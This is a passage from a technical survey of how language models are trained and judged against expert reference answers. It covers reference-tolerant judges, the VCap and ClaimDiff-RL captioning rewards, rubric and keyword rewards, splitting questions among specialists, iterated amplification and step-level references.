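| Judge | With the true reference (%) | With a false reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 |

GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference answer, while the other three judges often overruled it. They did so less often when the reference was false but plausible. GPT-4o, for instance, still graded according to such references 77.1% of the time.

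A judge can overrule a false reference by rejecting the answer that matches it or by accepting the true answer. Lee and colleagues found that judges' adherence to the reference fell most sharply when following it meant accepting a false answer. Rejecting that answer keeps the policy from learning the expert's mistake, but if the judge also rejects the true answer, the policy learns nothing from the question.

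At least some judges also accepted true answers. Qwen-2.5-72B went against the false reference in 64.9% of its verdicts. Only half of its verdicts were on false answers, so even if it rejected all of those, it must have accepted about 30% of the true ones.

#### How often the judges overrule rightly

Every replacement reference in this test was false, so the judges were right whenever they overruled one. The test can't show how often they would overrule a correct reference, but another experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The judge followed both references about equally well, which suggests that judges seldom overruled the original reference on questions they had probably got wrong themselves.

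The judges were also more likely to overrule a reference about a stable fact than one about something that changes quickly. They seem to overrule mainly where their knowledge is strong, as a tolerant judge should. But they might also overrule a correct reference that contradicts a common misconception, because a model may be as confident in the misconception as in a well-known fact. The questions had short factual answers, so the results may not apply to treatment plans or legal opinions.

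Developers can only partly control this behaviour through instructions. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop in GPT-4o's adherence on the science questions from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, though it reduced the drop for plausible false references from 22.0 points to 17.8.

Judges seem to overrule ordinary references less often. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from its judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, by hand and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference, used its own knowledge, and accepted a correct answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question.

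Feng and colleagues found that judges given only the references erred mostly by being too strict. In 624 verdicts, one such judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66. On 26 answers that were factually right but marked wrong against the references, these judges gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that could also consult retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

The acceptance formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the retrieved facts help. In a separate sample, wrong answers received an average score of about 0.03 from a reference-only judge and 0.07 from a judge with retrieved facts. If we treat average scores as acceptance rates and assume that 30% of departures from the expert's answer are right, about 80% of the departures that either judge accepts would be right, but the judge with the facts would accept more than twice as many right ones.

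### Whether a good judge needs a reference

A judge that can recognize when an answer is better than the expert's might not need the expert's answer. If it can tell whether the fifth obligation is in the lease, it can also check the other four. Shi and colleagues' results on everyday instructions give this some support, since their strongest judge agreed with human annotators almost as often without a reference as with one.

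The main argument for using a reference is that it gives the judge a fixed point of comparison. Xie and colleagues first tried scoring reports without one, rating each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of the scores were close to the maximum, so the judge could hardly separate good reports from poor ones.

They then added a reference report and had the judge declare a win, a tie or a loss. The policy was still much weaker than the model that wrote the references, so it lost nearly every time and the scores collapsed towards zero. The final method avoided both problems by scoring the two reports separately and giving partial credit for a near miss. But it also replaced the three-level ratings with a continuous scale from 0 to 10, so the improvement over the first attempt may not be due to the reference alone.

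A judge without a reference may also become less reliable as the model it grades gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It therefore accepted 83% of the strong model's wrong answers, and if it accepted a smaller share of the right ones, its reward would favour wrong answers.

The judge could instead write its own reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answers the question first and then compares the policy's answer with its own. This made judges better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but judges that were confidently wrong penalized correct answers, just as a judge can when an expert's reference is wrong. A panel of judges may not help much, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that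 nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

These results suggest using the reference where it is reliable and the judge's own competence only where the policy departs from the reference. Feng and colleagues built a grader that works roughly this way. It normally gives full marks to any answer that matches a reference and checks the others against retrieved facts. On new questions, it scored correct answers an average of 0.08 below full marks, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 below for the judges that saw only references. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the answers marked correct against the references were wrong. If the grader doesn't detect such an error, a policy that copies it still gets full marks, and a policy that gives the right answer can at best get the same score.

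## Using the reference to find errors instead of as a target

A tolerant judge often has only its own knowledge to decide whether a departure from the reference is an improvement, but some tasks offer better evidence. When a lawyer's reference summary of a lease disagrees with a model's, the judge can check both against the lease, so the reference only has to show which points to check.

In *VCap*, Xingyu Lu and colleagues apply this idea to image captions. Their judge model receives the image, a reference caption and the policy's caption, and treats the reference as partial evidence about the image. Where the two captions disagree, the judge relies on the image.

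### Where an imitation reward peaks

Lu and colleagues treat an image as a set of $N$ facts, such as the colour of a truck or the number of pedestrians. The reference contains $m$ of these facts, and the policy's caption contains $c$ correct facts and $k$ wrong ones. Their objection to similarity rewards is that these peak when a caption contains exactly the reference's facts, at $c = m$, no matter how many more facts the image contains.

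Suppose an image contains 20 facts and the reference states five of them. By Jaccard similarity, a copy of the reference scores 1 and a caption with all 20 facts scores 5/20, or 0.25.

This is a sketch of a proof, because it relies on the general form of such rewards and doesn't work through each one. It also assumes that the reward penalizes extra facts. A judge that scores a caption only by the share of the reference's facts it covers would give both captions the full score.

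### Coverage and undetected errors

The *VCap* reward has two main parts, one for covering the reference's facts and one for avoiding errors that the reference helps expose. To analyse both parts, Lu and colleagues assume that the reference's $m$ facts are a random sample of the $N$ facts in the image.

The first of these facts is in the policy's caption with probability $c/N$. If it is, the caption has $c-1$ other correct facts among the $N-1$ that remain, so the second is there with probability $(c-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The probability that the caption covers the whole reference is therefore

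$$P_{\text{cover}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

The second formula treats each wrong claim as a wrong entry in one of the $N$ slots. If the truck is silver and the caption calls it red, the error is in the slot for the truck's colour. The judge detects the error only if the reference also mentions that colour. The first error avoids the reference's slots with probability $(N-m)/N$, the second with probability $(N-m-1)/(N-1)$, and the probability that all $k$ errors escape detection is

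$$P_{\text{avoid}} = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

For an image with 20 facts, the formulas give these values:

| The policy's caption | Reference states 5 facts | Reference states 2 facts |
|---|---|---|
| *Probability of covering the reference* | | |
| 10 correct facts | 0.016 | 0.24 |
| 15 correct facts | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 20 correct facts | 1 | 1 |
| *Probability that no error is detected* | | |
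| No wrong claims | 1 | 1 |
| 1 wrong claim | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 wrong claims | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Both probabilities are highest for a caption that states all 20 facts and contains no mistakes, whether the reference is long or short. A shorter reference changes only how steeply the reward rises towards that point. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference can guide a policy well past the reference's own level, a form of weak-to-strong generalization.

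This peak exists only because the policy can't see the reference. A caption that states only the five facts in a particular reference also gets full marks, but the policy has to write its caption without knowing which five those are. The safest strategy is therefore to state everything a reference might mention. Extra facts help because the reference might include them, and they stop helping if the policy can predict which facts the reference will leave out.

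The reward in the experiments is less strict than the formulas. The judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, so partial coverage earns partial credit. If the completeness score were the share of the reference's facts that the caption covers, a caption with 15 of the 20 facts would average 0.75 against a reference of any length. A shorter reference would make the score noisier, but the slope would be the same and the peak would still be at 20 facts.

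### Results of the training

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 29,000 images. The original model wrote the first set of references before training began. In each training step, the policy wrote eight captions for an image. For a second round, the trained model wrote new references, and the researchers restarted training from the original model.

CapMAS, a captioning test, averages an overall rating with scores for coverage and factual accuracy. The model's average rose from 77.91 before training to 81.52 after the first round and 83.53 after the second, compared with 81.36 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement came from factual accuracy, which rose from 76.25 to 86.42 over the two rounds, while coverage rose from 71.30 to 74.18. On a second test, DecapBench, the average rose from 69.17 to 73.32 after the first round and 73.67 after the second.

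The model therefore surpassed its first references, at least by these tests. But selecting the best of its own captions did not have this effect when Lu and colleagues had the untrained model write eight captions per image and trained a fresh copy to imitate the highest-scoring one. That copy scored 77.65 on CapMAS, slightly below the starting point.

According to the formulas, better references speed up learning but don't change its peak. Yet the second round ended two points higher than the first, though both started with the same model and made one pass over the same images. The first round may have stopped before reaching the peak, or the peak may depend on the references. A longer run with the original references could show which explanation is right.

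#### The human evaluation

Automatic judges produced all of these scores, so Lu and colleagues also had people compare five models' captions for each of 500 new images. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the policy, first listed possible omissions and errors in each caption. The human annotators then checked these lists and ranked the captions.

| Captions by | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average rank from humans | Average rank from the reward | Average length (words) |
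|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VCap*, second round | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 1.46 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 3.42 | 446 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 4.21 | 351 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 3.71 | 372 |

The trained model came first in the human ranking and had the fewest omissions, but the comparison of omissions favours it. The evaluation checked each caption against the other four, so Seed's caption had to match the details in a 1,511-word rival, while the longest caption was checked only against shorter ones. The evaluation may also undercount errors, because a claim that appears in only one caption is less likely to be challenged.

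The captions' length is itself a drawback. *CapRL* (2025), which instead rewards captions that help another model answer questions about the image, warns that model judges can reward either wordiness or brevity. In a *VCap* example showing a street scene with a flowering tree, the second-round caption calls the perspective "slightly voyeuristic" and adds whole paragraphs on colour and mood, but omits a utility pole and the pale band on a pedestrian's jacket, both of which the first-round caption had included. The annotators ignored comments on mood, so their counts don't show whether readers would want such a caption.

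Lu and colleagues also compared how the reward and human annotators ranked each pair of captions. The two agreed on 61.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% the researchers give as chance. But they counted ties as agreement, and annotators had to rank the captions without ties, so the ties presumably came from the reward. A reward that tied on 22% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest would also reach about 61%. The overall rankings of the models are more reassuring, since people and the reward put the same model first and the same two last. The reward rated the top model's captions higher than people did, as one would expect for a model trained to maximize that reward.

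### How strong the judge was

If the judge knew much more than the policy, the improvement might come from the judge, in which case we would learn little about weak references from it. *VCap* does not name the judge model used in training. *ContextRL* (2026), an earlier paper with the same first author and the same 8-billion-parameter policy, used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. *VCap* may have used a judge of similar size, but this is weak evidence.

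The human evaluation gives some idea of how well a larger model in that family finds errors and omissions. Annotators confirmed 3,101 of the 7,099 errors that Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct reported, or 44%, and about 59% of the omissions. As a captioner, this model scored 77.60 on CapMAS, slightly less than the untrained policy. If the training judge was no better at captioning, the policy did not improve by learning from a better captioner. A judge that reports many false errors can still be useful if it does so about equally for good and bad captions, because the update depends only on differences within each group of eight.

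Lu and colleagues ran a more direct test that doesn't require knowing the judge's identity. They repeated the first round with a judge that saw the image but no reference. If the judge's own knowledge had driven the improvement, the policy should still have improved, but it scored 77.65 on CapMAS, slightly below the untrained model.

Other studies also suggest that a reference helps a judge notice problems. *ContextRL* collected about 30,000 responses to questions about images that reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Its 32-billion-parameter judge caught 46% of these without a reference, 50% when it saw the right final answer and 82% when it saw a full solution. With the full solution, it did as well as the 235-billion-parameter model. The 82% figure is probably too high, because *ContextRL* selected the responses partly by using the same judge with the full solution.

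*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a similar method and comparison for captions. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, checked one trained model's captions of 160 images with and without a human-written reference. It found an average of 1.52 false claims and 0.80 omissions per caption with the reference, and 0.97 and 0.44 without it. Since the captions were the same, the judge either missed problems without the reference or raised more false alarms with it. A human audit of about 300 of its verdicts on errors and omissions found that 87% were right, so missed problems are the more likely explanation. A judge can more easily check a specific detail, such as whether there is a utility pole on the right, than work out unaided what a long caption has left out.

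### Whether the image matters

Lu and colleagues also trained the policy with a judge that saw the two captions but not the image. This judge could not tell which caption was right when they disagreed, but the policy performed only slightly worse.

| What the judge saw | CapMAS average | CapMAS factual accuracy | DecapBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and reference | 81.52 | 81.48 | 73.32 |
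| Reference only | 81.04 | 81.37 | 71.66 |
| Image only | 77.65 | 76.27 | 69.52 |
| No training | 77.91 | 76.25 | 69.17 |

Hiding the image lowered the CapMAS score by 0.48 points, compared with 3.87 for hiding the reference. Without the image, the policy kept 87% of its improvement on CapMAS and 60% on DecapBench. Factual accuracy barely changed, although an arbiter should have helped most there. The paper gives one score per setting, so a difference as small as 0.48 could be noise.

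A judge that sees only the two captions compares the policy's caption with the reference, yet the policy still surpassed the model that wrote the references. One explanation is that the judge looked for omissions and contradictions but did not penalize extra facts. A caption could then add details without penalty and earn credit for any that the reference also mentioned. The proof sketch about imitation doesn't apply to such a reward, whether or not the judge sees the image.

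Accuracy may have risen because the model's errors were random. The same model wrote the reference and, at least at the start, the policy's captions, and its mistakes probably varied between attempts. A claim that contradicts another of the model's captions is more likely to be wrong than one that recurs, so penalizing contradictions favours the claims the model makes consistently. This resembles the majority vote among chess players. Consistent with this explanation, factual accuracy fell to 76.03 when Lu and colleagues gave the correctness score no weight.

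These explanations are tentative because no run used a judge that penalized extra facts. The image may also matter more when references contain more mistakes. If the first references were mostly accurate, the judge would rarely have needed to overrule them.

### Counting the reference's errors too

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives the image a more explicit role. Its judge lists the differences between the two captions and decides, for each one, whether the image supports the policy's caption, the reference, both or neither. One version of the reward then compares the two captions' errors:

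$$R = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_{\text{policy}} - E_{\text{reference}}}{W\,D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of differences, each $E$ is a caption's number of errors weighted by severity, and $W$ is the largest weight. If the captions differ on 10 points and all errors count equally, a policy's caption with two errors scores 0.65 against a reference with five, and 0.35 if the numbers are reversed. A copy of the reference has no differences from it and receives a fixed neutral reward. This scoring is the fourth degree of tolerance described earlier, in which a better answer earns extra marks. It depends on the judge seeing the image.

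The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter policy that had learned to imitate captions from Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, which also wrote the references and acted as judge. Training with the reward above raised the policy's average on a public captioning test from 69.5 to 71.5, still below Gemini's 75.7. But the policy narrowly surpassed Gemini at counting objects (49.8 to 48.5), describing spatial relations (64.2 to 62.8) and recognizing scenes (81.1 to 80.3).

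By contrast, when the judge saw the same reference and image but returned a single overall score, the policy's average fell to 67.9. The captions became much shorter, because a policy can avoid errors by saying less. So besides seeing the reference, the judge has to count omissions separately from errors, as both *VCap* and *ClaimDiff-RL* require.

Even then, completeness and accuracy conflict more than implied by *VCap*'s formulas, which assume that a policy can add correct facts and reduce errors independently. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, heavier penalties for serious errors reduced false claims from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised omissions from 0.49 to 0.92. Similarly, in *VCap*'s own video experiments, the policy answered more test questions correctly after the first round, but its rate of inconsistent answers rose from 11.77% to 14.01%.

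### Facts that no reference mentions

The formulas put the peak at a complete caption because they treat every fact as equally likely to appear in a reference. Real authors notice some things more readily than others. Suppose an author can perceive only 12 of an image's 20 facts. A caption that states those 12 covers every reference this author could write. Adding the other eight doesn't raise the score, and errors about them never contradict the reference. So the peak is at 12 facts, and longer references from the same author wouldn't move it.

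Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. If the reference and the policy's caption both misread a sign in the same way, the judge has no disagreement to examine. Such mistakes are especially likely in *VCap*, where the untrained policy wrote the references. The method can remove errors that vary between attempts, but it can miss systematic ones.

The judge might still notice a missing fact or a shared mistake by itself, because its actual instructions are broader than the formulas and include checking whether the caption covers "all objects in detail". But the policy gained almost nothing from a judge that had only the image, so this is probably a weak safeguard. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that its judge is less likely to evaluate something the reference leaves out.

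New references widen the range of what training can teach only if their author mentions new things. *VCap*'s second round could draw on details that the untrained model mentioned only occasionally and the trained model mentioned often. If the model can't detect a detail at all, further rounds won't add it. References from several authors would help where one notices details that another misses.

Models produced all the training references in both studies, so neither study tests the method on expert answers. In the lease example, a policy would lose nothing by adding the obligation the lawyer missed. It would learn to look for such obligations if other lawyers listed them in their summaries of similar leases. If every lawyer overlooks the same kind of clause, the policy gains nothing by finding it, even though the judge has the lease. For a treatment plan, the judge has no equivalent of the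 lease, because a patient's records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

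## Expert references for smaller subquestions

When the judge has no document like the lease to check an answer against, developers can still get more out of experts by splitting an expert's answer into separate points and scoring the policy on each one. They can also split the question, have someone who has mastered each part write a reference answer for it, and train the policy on those references. Both methods replace one overall score with many small ones, but splitting the question can draw on more knowledge because different experts can answer different parts, whereas the points in a single answer are limited to what its author knew.

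### Splitting the answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the question and its reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One version of the reward adds up the items:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

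The researchers used the single-mark version to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, and tested the model on another 1,000.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, no reference or rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, comparing with the reference | 31.7 |
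| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9 |

Turning the reference into a rubric led to a score 4.2 points higher than comparing answers with the reference directly. Some of this gain may exist because the test also scores answers with rubrics. The physicians' rubrics probably weren't worse than the model's, because the paper reports 37.2% elsewhere for rubrics that the same model wrote from references, so differences of about a point could be noise.

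A rubric item can copy the reference author's judgment. One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting cautiously with about 150, and an essential rubric item requires the same recommendation. With the weights above, an answer that met every other criterion but gave a different dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even if its dose was better for the patient.

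The model that writes the rubric can add things the reference answer leaves out. For a question about dissolving boric acid, the reference is a single sentence stating that the acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric, written by o3-mini, has seven items, including an explanation of how the solvents differ in polarity. The reference meets only two of them and would score about 0.36. A policy can easily score higher than the reference, and the limit on the reward comes from o3-mini's rubric.

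#### Keywords from the reference

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, stay closer to the reference. A language model lists the key points an answer must address, then picks short keywords for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of its text. Half of the reward depends on how well the policy's answer reproduces them:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,\,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|)}$$

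$M$ is the number of key points. $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence of those keywords in the policy's answer, including repeats. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the lawyer's keywords for one obligation in the lease are "monthly rent", "first day" and "late fee". A summary that uses them in that order scores 1. A summary that moves the late fee to the start scores 2/3, and one that keeps the order but mentions the late fee twice scores 3/4.

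The other half of the reward comes from small programs that check properties of the reference's style, such as its length and formatting.

A summary that adds the obligation the lawyer missed would usually get the same keyword score, because the added text contains none of the keywords. This better summary therefore ties with a copy of the lawyer's, unless it loses style marks for its extra length. A summary that contradicts the lawyer still loses marks.

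GPT-4o-mini wrote the references in this study, so the study is weaker evidence about human experts. After training on 10,000 questions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended answers. Training it to imitate the same number of references gave 26.7, and imitating ten times as many gave 30.5. Training with a judge that scored answers against rubrics, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave 28.3. When Jiang and colleagues ignored the order of the keywords and rewarded only the share present, the model wrote very long answers to fit more of them in and averaged only 17.8.

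When a weaker model, Llama-3-70B, wrote both the references and the checks, the average dropped from 31.1 to 28.9. Imitation dropped by about the same amount, from 26.7 to 24.8. The author's quality therefore matters about as much when the policy learns from points as when it learns from the full text. This fits the ceiling argument but doesn't prove that the author's level is a maximum.

### Criteria from more than one source

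Developers can raise the limit by pooling points from several experts. Suppose a second lawyer lists three of the first lawyer's four obligations, plus a fifth that the first lawyer missed. If the rubric includes all five, a copy of either lawyer's list scores 4/5. A policy must combine the two lists to get full marks, so the best-scoring answer is now better than either reference.

The effect of using several references depends on how developers combine them. Jiang and colleagues used three references per question and gave credit for the best match on each key point, so the reward tolerated more variation in wording without requiring the policy to cover everything in all three. A single reference did almost as well, with an average of 30.7. Pooling the key points from every reference into one rubric requires the policy to cover more, but it also includes the experts' mistakes. If two doctors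 recommend different doses and both doses become essential items, no answer can satisfy the rubric.

Criteria can also come from comparing answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric after reading eight sample answers to the same question. If more than two samples met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. For example, "explains the tenant's obligations" might become "states when the rent is due" and "states who pays for repairs". The researchers discarded criteria that repeated others and stopped when 15 proposals had failed. The average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

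One test of the rubrics had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 73.3% with the refined rubrics. Its accuracy fell to 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone, so adding criteria helps only if the criteria are good.

These rubrics don't depend on one reference author, but they do depend on an assumption about which model writes better answers. Shen and colleagues discarded any criterion that favoured answers from Llama-3-8B over answers from the stronger GPT-4o. This usually removes bad criteria, but it also removes good ones in areas where the weaker model is better. And if none of the eight sample answers has a certain merit, the model writing the rubric may not include a criterion for it.

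### Splitting the question

Suppose a company asks whether to buy a polluted factory site. An environmental engineer can estimate the cost of cleaning it up, a lawyer can say who is liable for the old pollution, and an accountant can work out the tax. If each is right 95% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time in the other two, an expert working alone would get all three parts right 34% of the time. If each expert answered only the part in their own field, all three parts would be right 86% of the time.

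A developer could score a policy against all three subquestion references, then train it to combine the parts into advice that none of the three specialists could have written. The five-step argument still applies within each part, but the overall limit is now the specialists' combined knowledge, which can far exceed what any one of them knows.

Specialists can also help just by ruling out answers from their own fields, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. Each multiple-choice question goes to one randomly chosen specialist. When the specialist rules an option out, a model passes if it chose a different one. If the model passes on a share $q$ of such questions, and each question has $K$ options, its estimated accuracy is

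$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that guesses at random avoids the rejected one 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 25%. A model that avoids it 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. At that accuracy, a developer needs nearly four times as many of these judgments as full answers to get an equally precise estimate.

### Iterated amplification

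Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train on answers that an expert assembles from parts. They had in mind tasks that no person can perform or judge alone, such as designing a transit system. Their method, *iterated amplification*, repeats four steps:

1. An expert receives a question and asks a simpler subquestion that would help to answer it.
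2. The current model answers the subquestion. The expert may ask several more.
3. The expert combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the expert can answer without help. Once it can answer simple questions, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns those too. A second model learns to imitate the expert's choices, so the expert doesn't have to take part in every round.

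For example, in one of their test tasks, each of 64 items in a list points to another item, and the model has to say where a chain of jumps ends. To find the result of 16 jumps, the expert asks where the first eight lead, then where eight more lead from there. The expert can handle two or three jumps by looking them up. Once the model has learned those, it and the expert can together manage up to seven jumps, then 15, 31 and 63.

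Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples from the expert of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But the expert was a simple program, and the researchers note that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real questions.

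The reference author in this case is a team of the expert and several copies of the current model. The team's answers improve as the model does, much as the search in AlphaGo Zero produced better targets as its network improved. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each game. Amplification has no such outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the expert splits questions and combines the results. If the expert always gives too much weight to construction costs, the model learns to do the same at every level.

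The method also depends on the team doing better than the model alone, though even a small advantage gives the model something to learn. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides some early evidence that such teams can do better. On two question-answering tests, people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had done without its help. But the participants didn't have to split the questions, and specialists could already answer them.

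This approach trains the model to copy the team, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it *imitative amplification*. Christiano and colleagues suspected that turning the team's judgments into a reward would be better for many important applications. If that reward strictly measured agreement with the team, it would penalize a model for doing better than the team, but the team in the next round would include the improved model.

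### References for each step

More recent experiments apply references to the steps of a solution. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, took 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, and cut each solution at its numbered steps. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw the problem and the steps so far, then reasoned freely before writing the next one. The judge ignored the reasoning and compared only the step with R1's:

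$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of elements in the matching stretches of the two texts, and $T$ is the total number of elements in both. An identical step scores 1.

| What the policy learned from | Average over mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6 |
| Imitating the full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| Reward for similarity, whole solution at once | 25.9 |
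| Reward for similarity, step by step | 27.6 |
| Step by step, then reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

Step references help most when the policy almost never solves the whole problem, because a reward for the final answer then teaches it almost nothing. The advantage over whole solutions may be smaller than reported, since the average is given as 27.6 but the seven scores behind it average only 26.9. Two of the tests, AIME24 and AIME25, have just 30 problems each, so solving one more problem can change a score by 3.3 points. The step-by-step policy's average also fell back to 24.7 when the researchers kept examples on which all of its attempts earned similar scores.

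The approach worked better for repairing software. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them fixed 14.8% of test problems when told which files to edit, compared with 8.4% for a similar model trained by imitation.

#### A better route can lose marks

Rewarding similarity to each expert step can penalize a policy for solving the problem in a better way. Suppose the question is 17 × 23 and the expert's first step is "17 × 20 = 340". Since 17 and 23 are each 3 away from 20, the policy writes "20² − 3² = 391", which solves the whole problem in one step. If we count each number and sign as an element, the two steps share only the equals sign and the reward is 0.2. The incorrect step "17 × 20 = 360" would have received 0.8.

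The same thing can happen with steps in reasoning about images. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) trains a model to follow an expert model's path from what the expert sees to what it concludes. A policy that reached the right conclusion from a different detail in the image would depart from that path.

Developers can reduce this problem by scoring results that any good solution needs, without requiring a particular method. For example, a judge could check for the cost of cleaning up the factory site without requiring the engineer's method. Developers can also use step references only at the start of training, then reward the final answer equally however the policy reaches it. Deng and colleagues got their best result this way.

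#### Splitting the reward without references

The newest experiment, from September 2026, uses no references for the parts of a task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) list the skills each task requires. The policy attempts the task, receives one overall reward, and then grades itself from 1 to 5 on each skill. The grades divide the reward but can't increase it, so the policy gains nothing by giving itself high marks on every skill.

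For example, suppose two attempts at a science experiment both earn a reward of 0.4. In one, the policy fails to collect the right items, and in the other it collects them but misreads the result. An ordinary update would treat the two attempts alike. If the policy gives the failed skill a rating of 1 and the other skill a rating of 5, each attempt's full 0.4 is credited to the skill it performed well. Training can then encourage the good part of each attempt and discourage the bad part.

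Compared with ordinary training, the method raised scores by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, and by 9.8 on FrozenLake, a navigation game. It made no clear difference on questions that require several searches or on long research reports. Those tasks are closer to the work developers collect expert answers for, so the gains may not carry over to that work. Terzolo and colleagues also let the policy retry failed attempts, which may explain some of the improvement, and their margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

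### How errors build up

An answer with $n$ parts is right only if every part is right. If the reference for each part is independently right with probability $p$, all $n$ are right with probability $p^n$.

| Number of parts | 90% reliable | 95% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If a question is split into ten parts and experts are 95% reliable on each, they get all ten references right only 60% of the time. Splitting the question further can make each part easier, but it also adds more parts that could be wrong. If going from ten parts to 20 raised reliability on each part from 95% to 97%, the chance of getting every reference right would still fall from 60% to 54%.

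The policy may do better than these figures, which describe only the references. If the judge scores each part separately, one wrong reference affects only that part of the reward. A policy that sees many similar subquestions can also learn to avoid the experts' random errors, as it can with whole answers. Systematic errors remain, and splitting questions can spread them. If the engineer always underestimates the cost of removing contaminated soil, every answer that uses this estimate will be too optimistic.

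The same problem arises at every level of amplification, because the model learns from answers that depend on its own earlier ones. In the jumping task, each level needs two correct answers from the level below. If the model got 99% of the easiest questions right and errors compounded, it would get only 85% right four levels up. Christiano and colleagues found a slight drop in accuracy from each level to the next. Their expert program returned a question mark when the model's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which kept some errors from reaching the next level.

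### Choosing the parts

The references for the factory site could all be correct and the overall advice could still be wrong. The company may not be able to build if a protected species lives there, but nobody asked a biologist. The engineer, lawyer and accountant can each check their own part without noticing that the question about wildlife is missing. Deciding how to divide a problem into subquestions takes its own expertise, and developers usually have no reference answer for it.

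Experts' finished work often doesn't show how they divided it into steps. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) trains a model on expert layouts for computer chips. The layouts show where each large block of circuitry ended up but not the order in which the expert placed them. The researchers assume an order and treat each placement as a step for the model to learn, though a different order would have produced different steps from the same layout.

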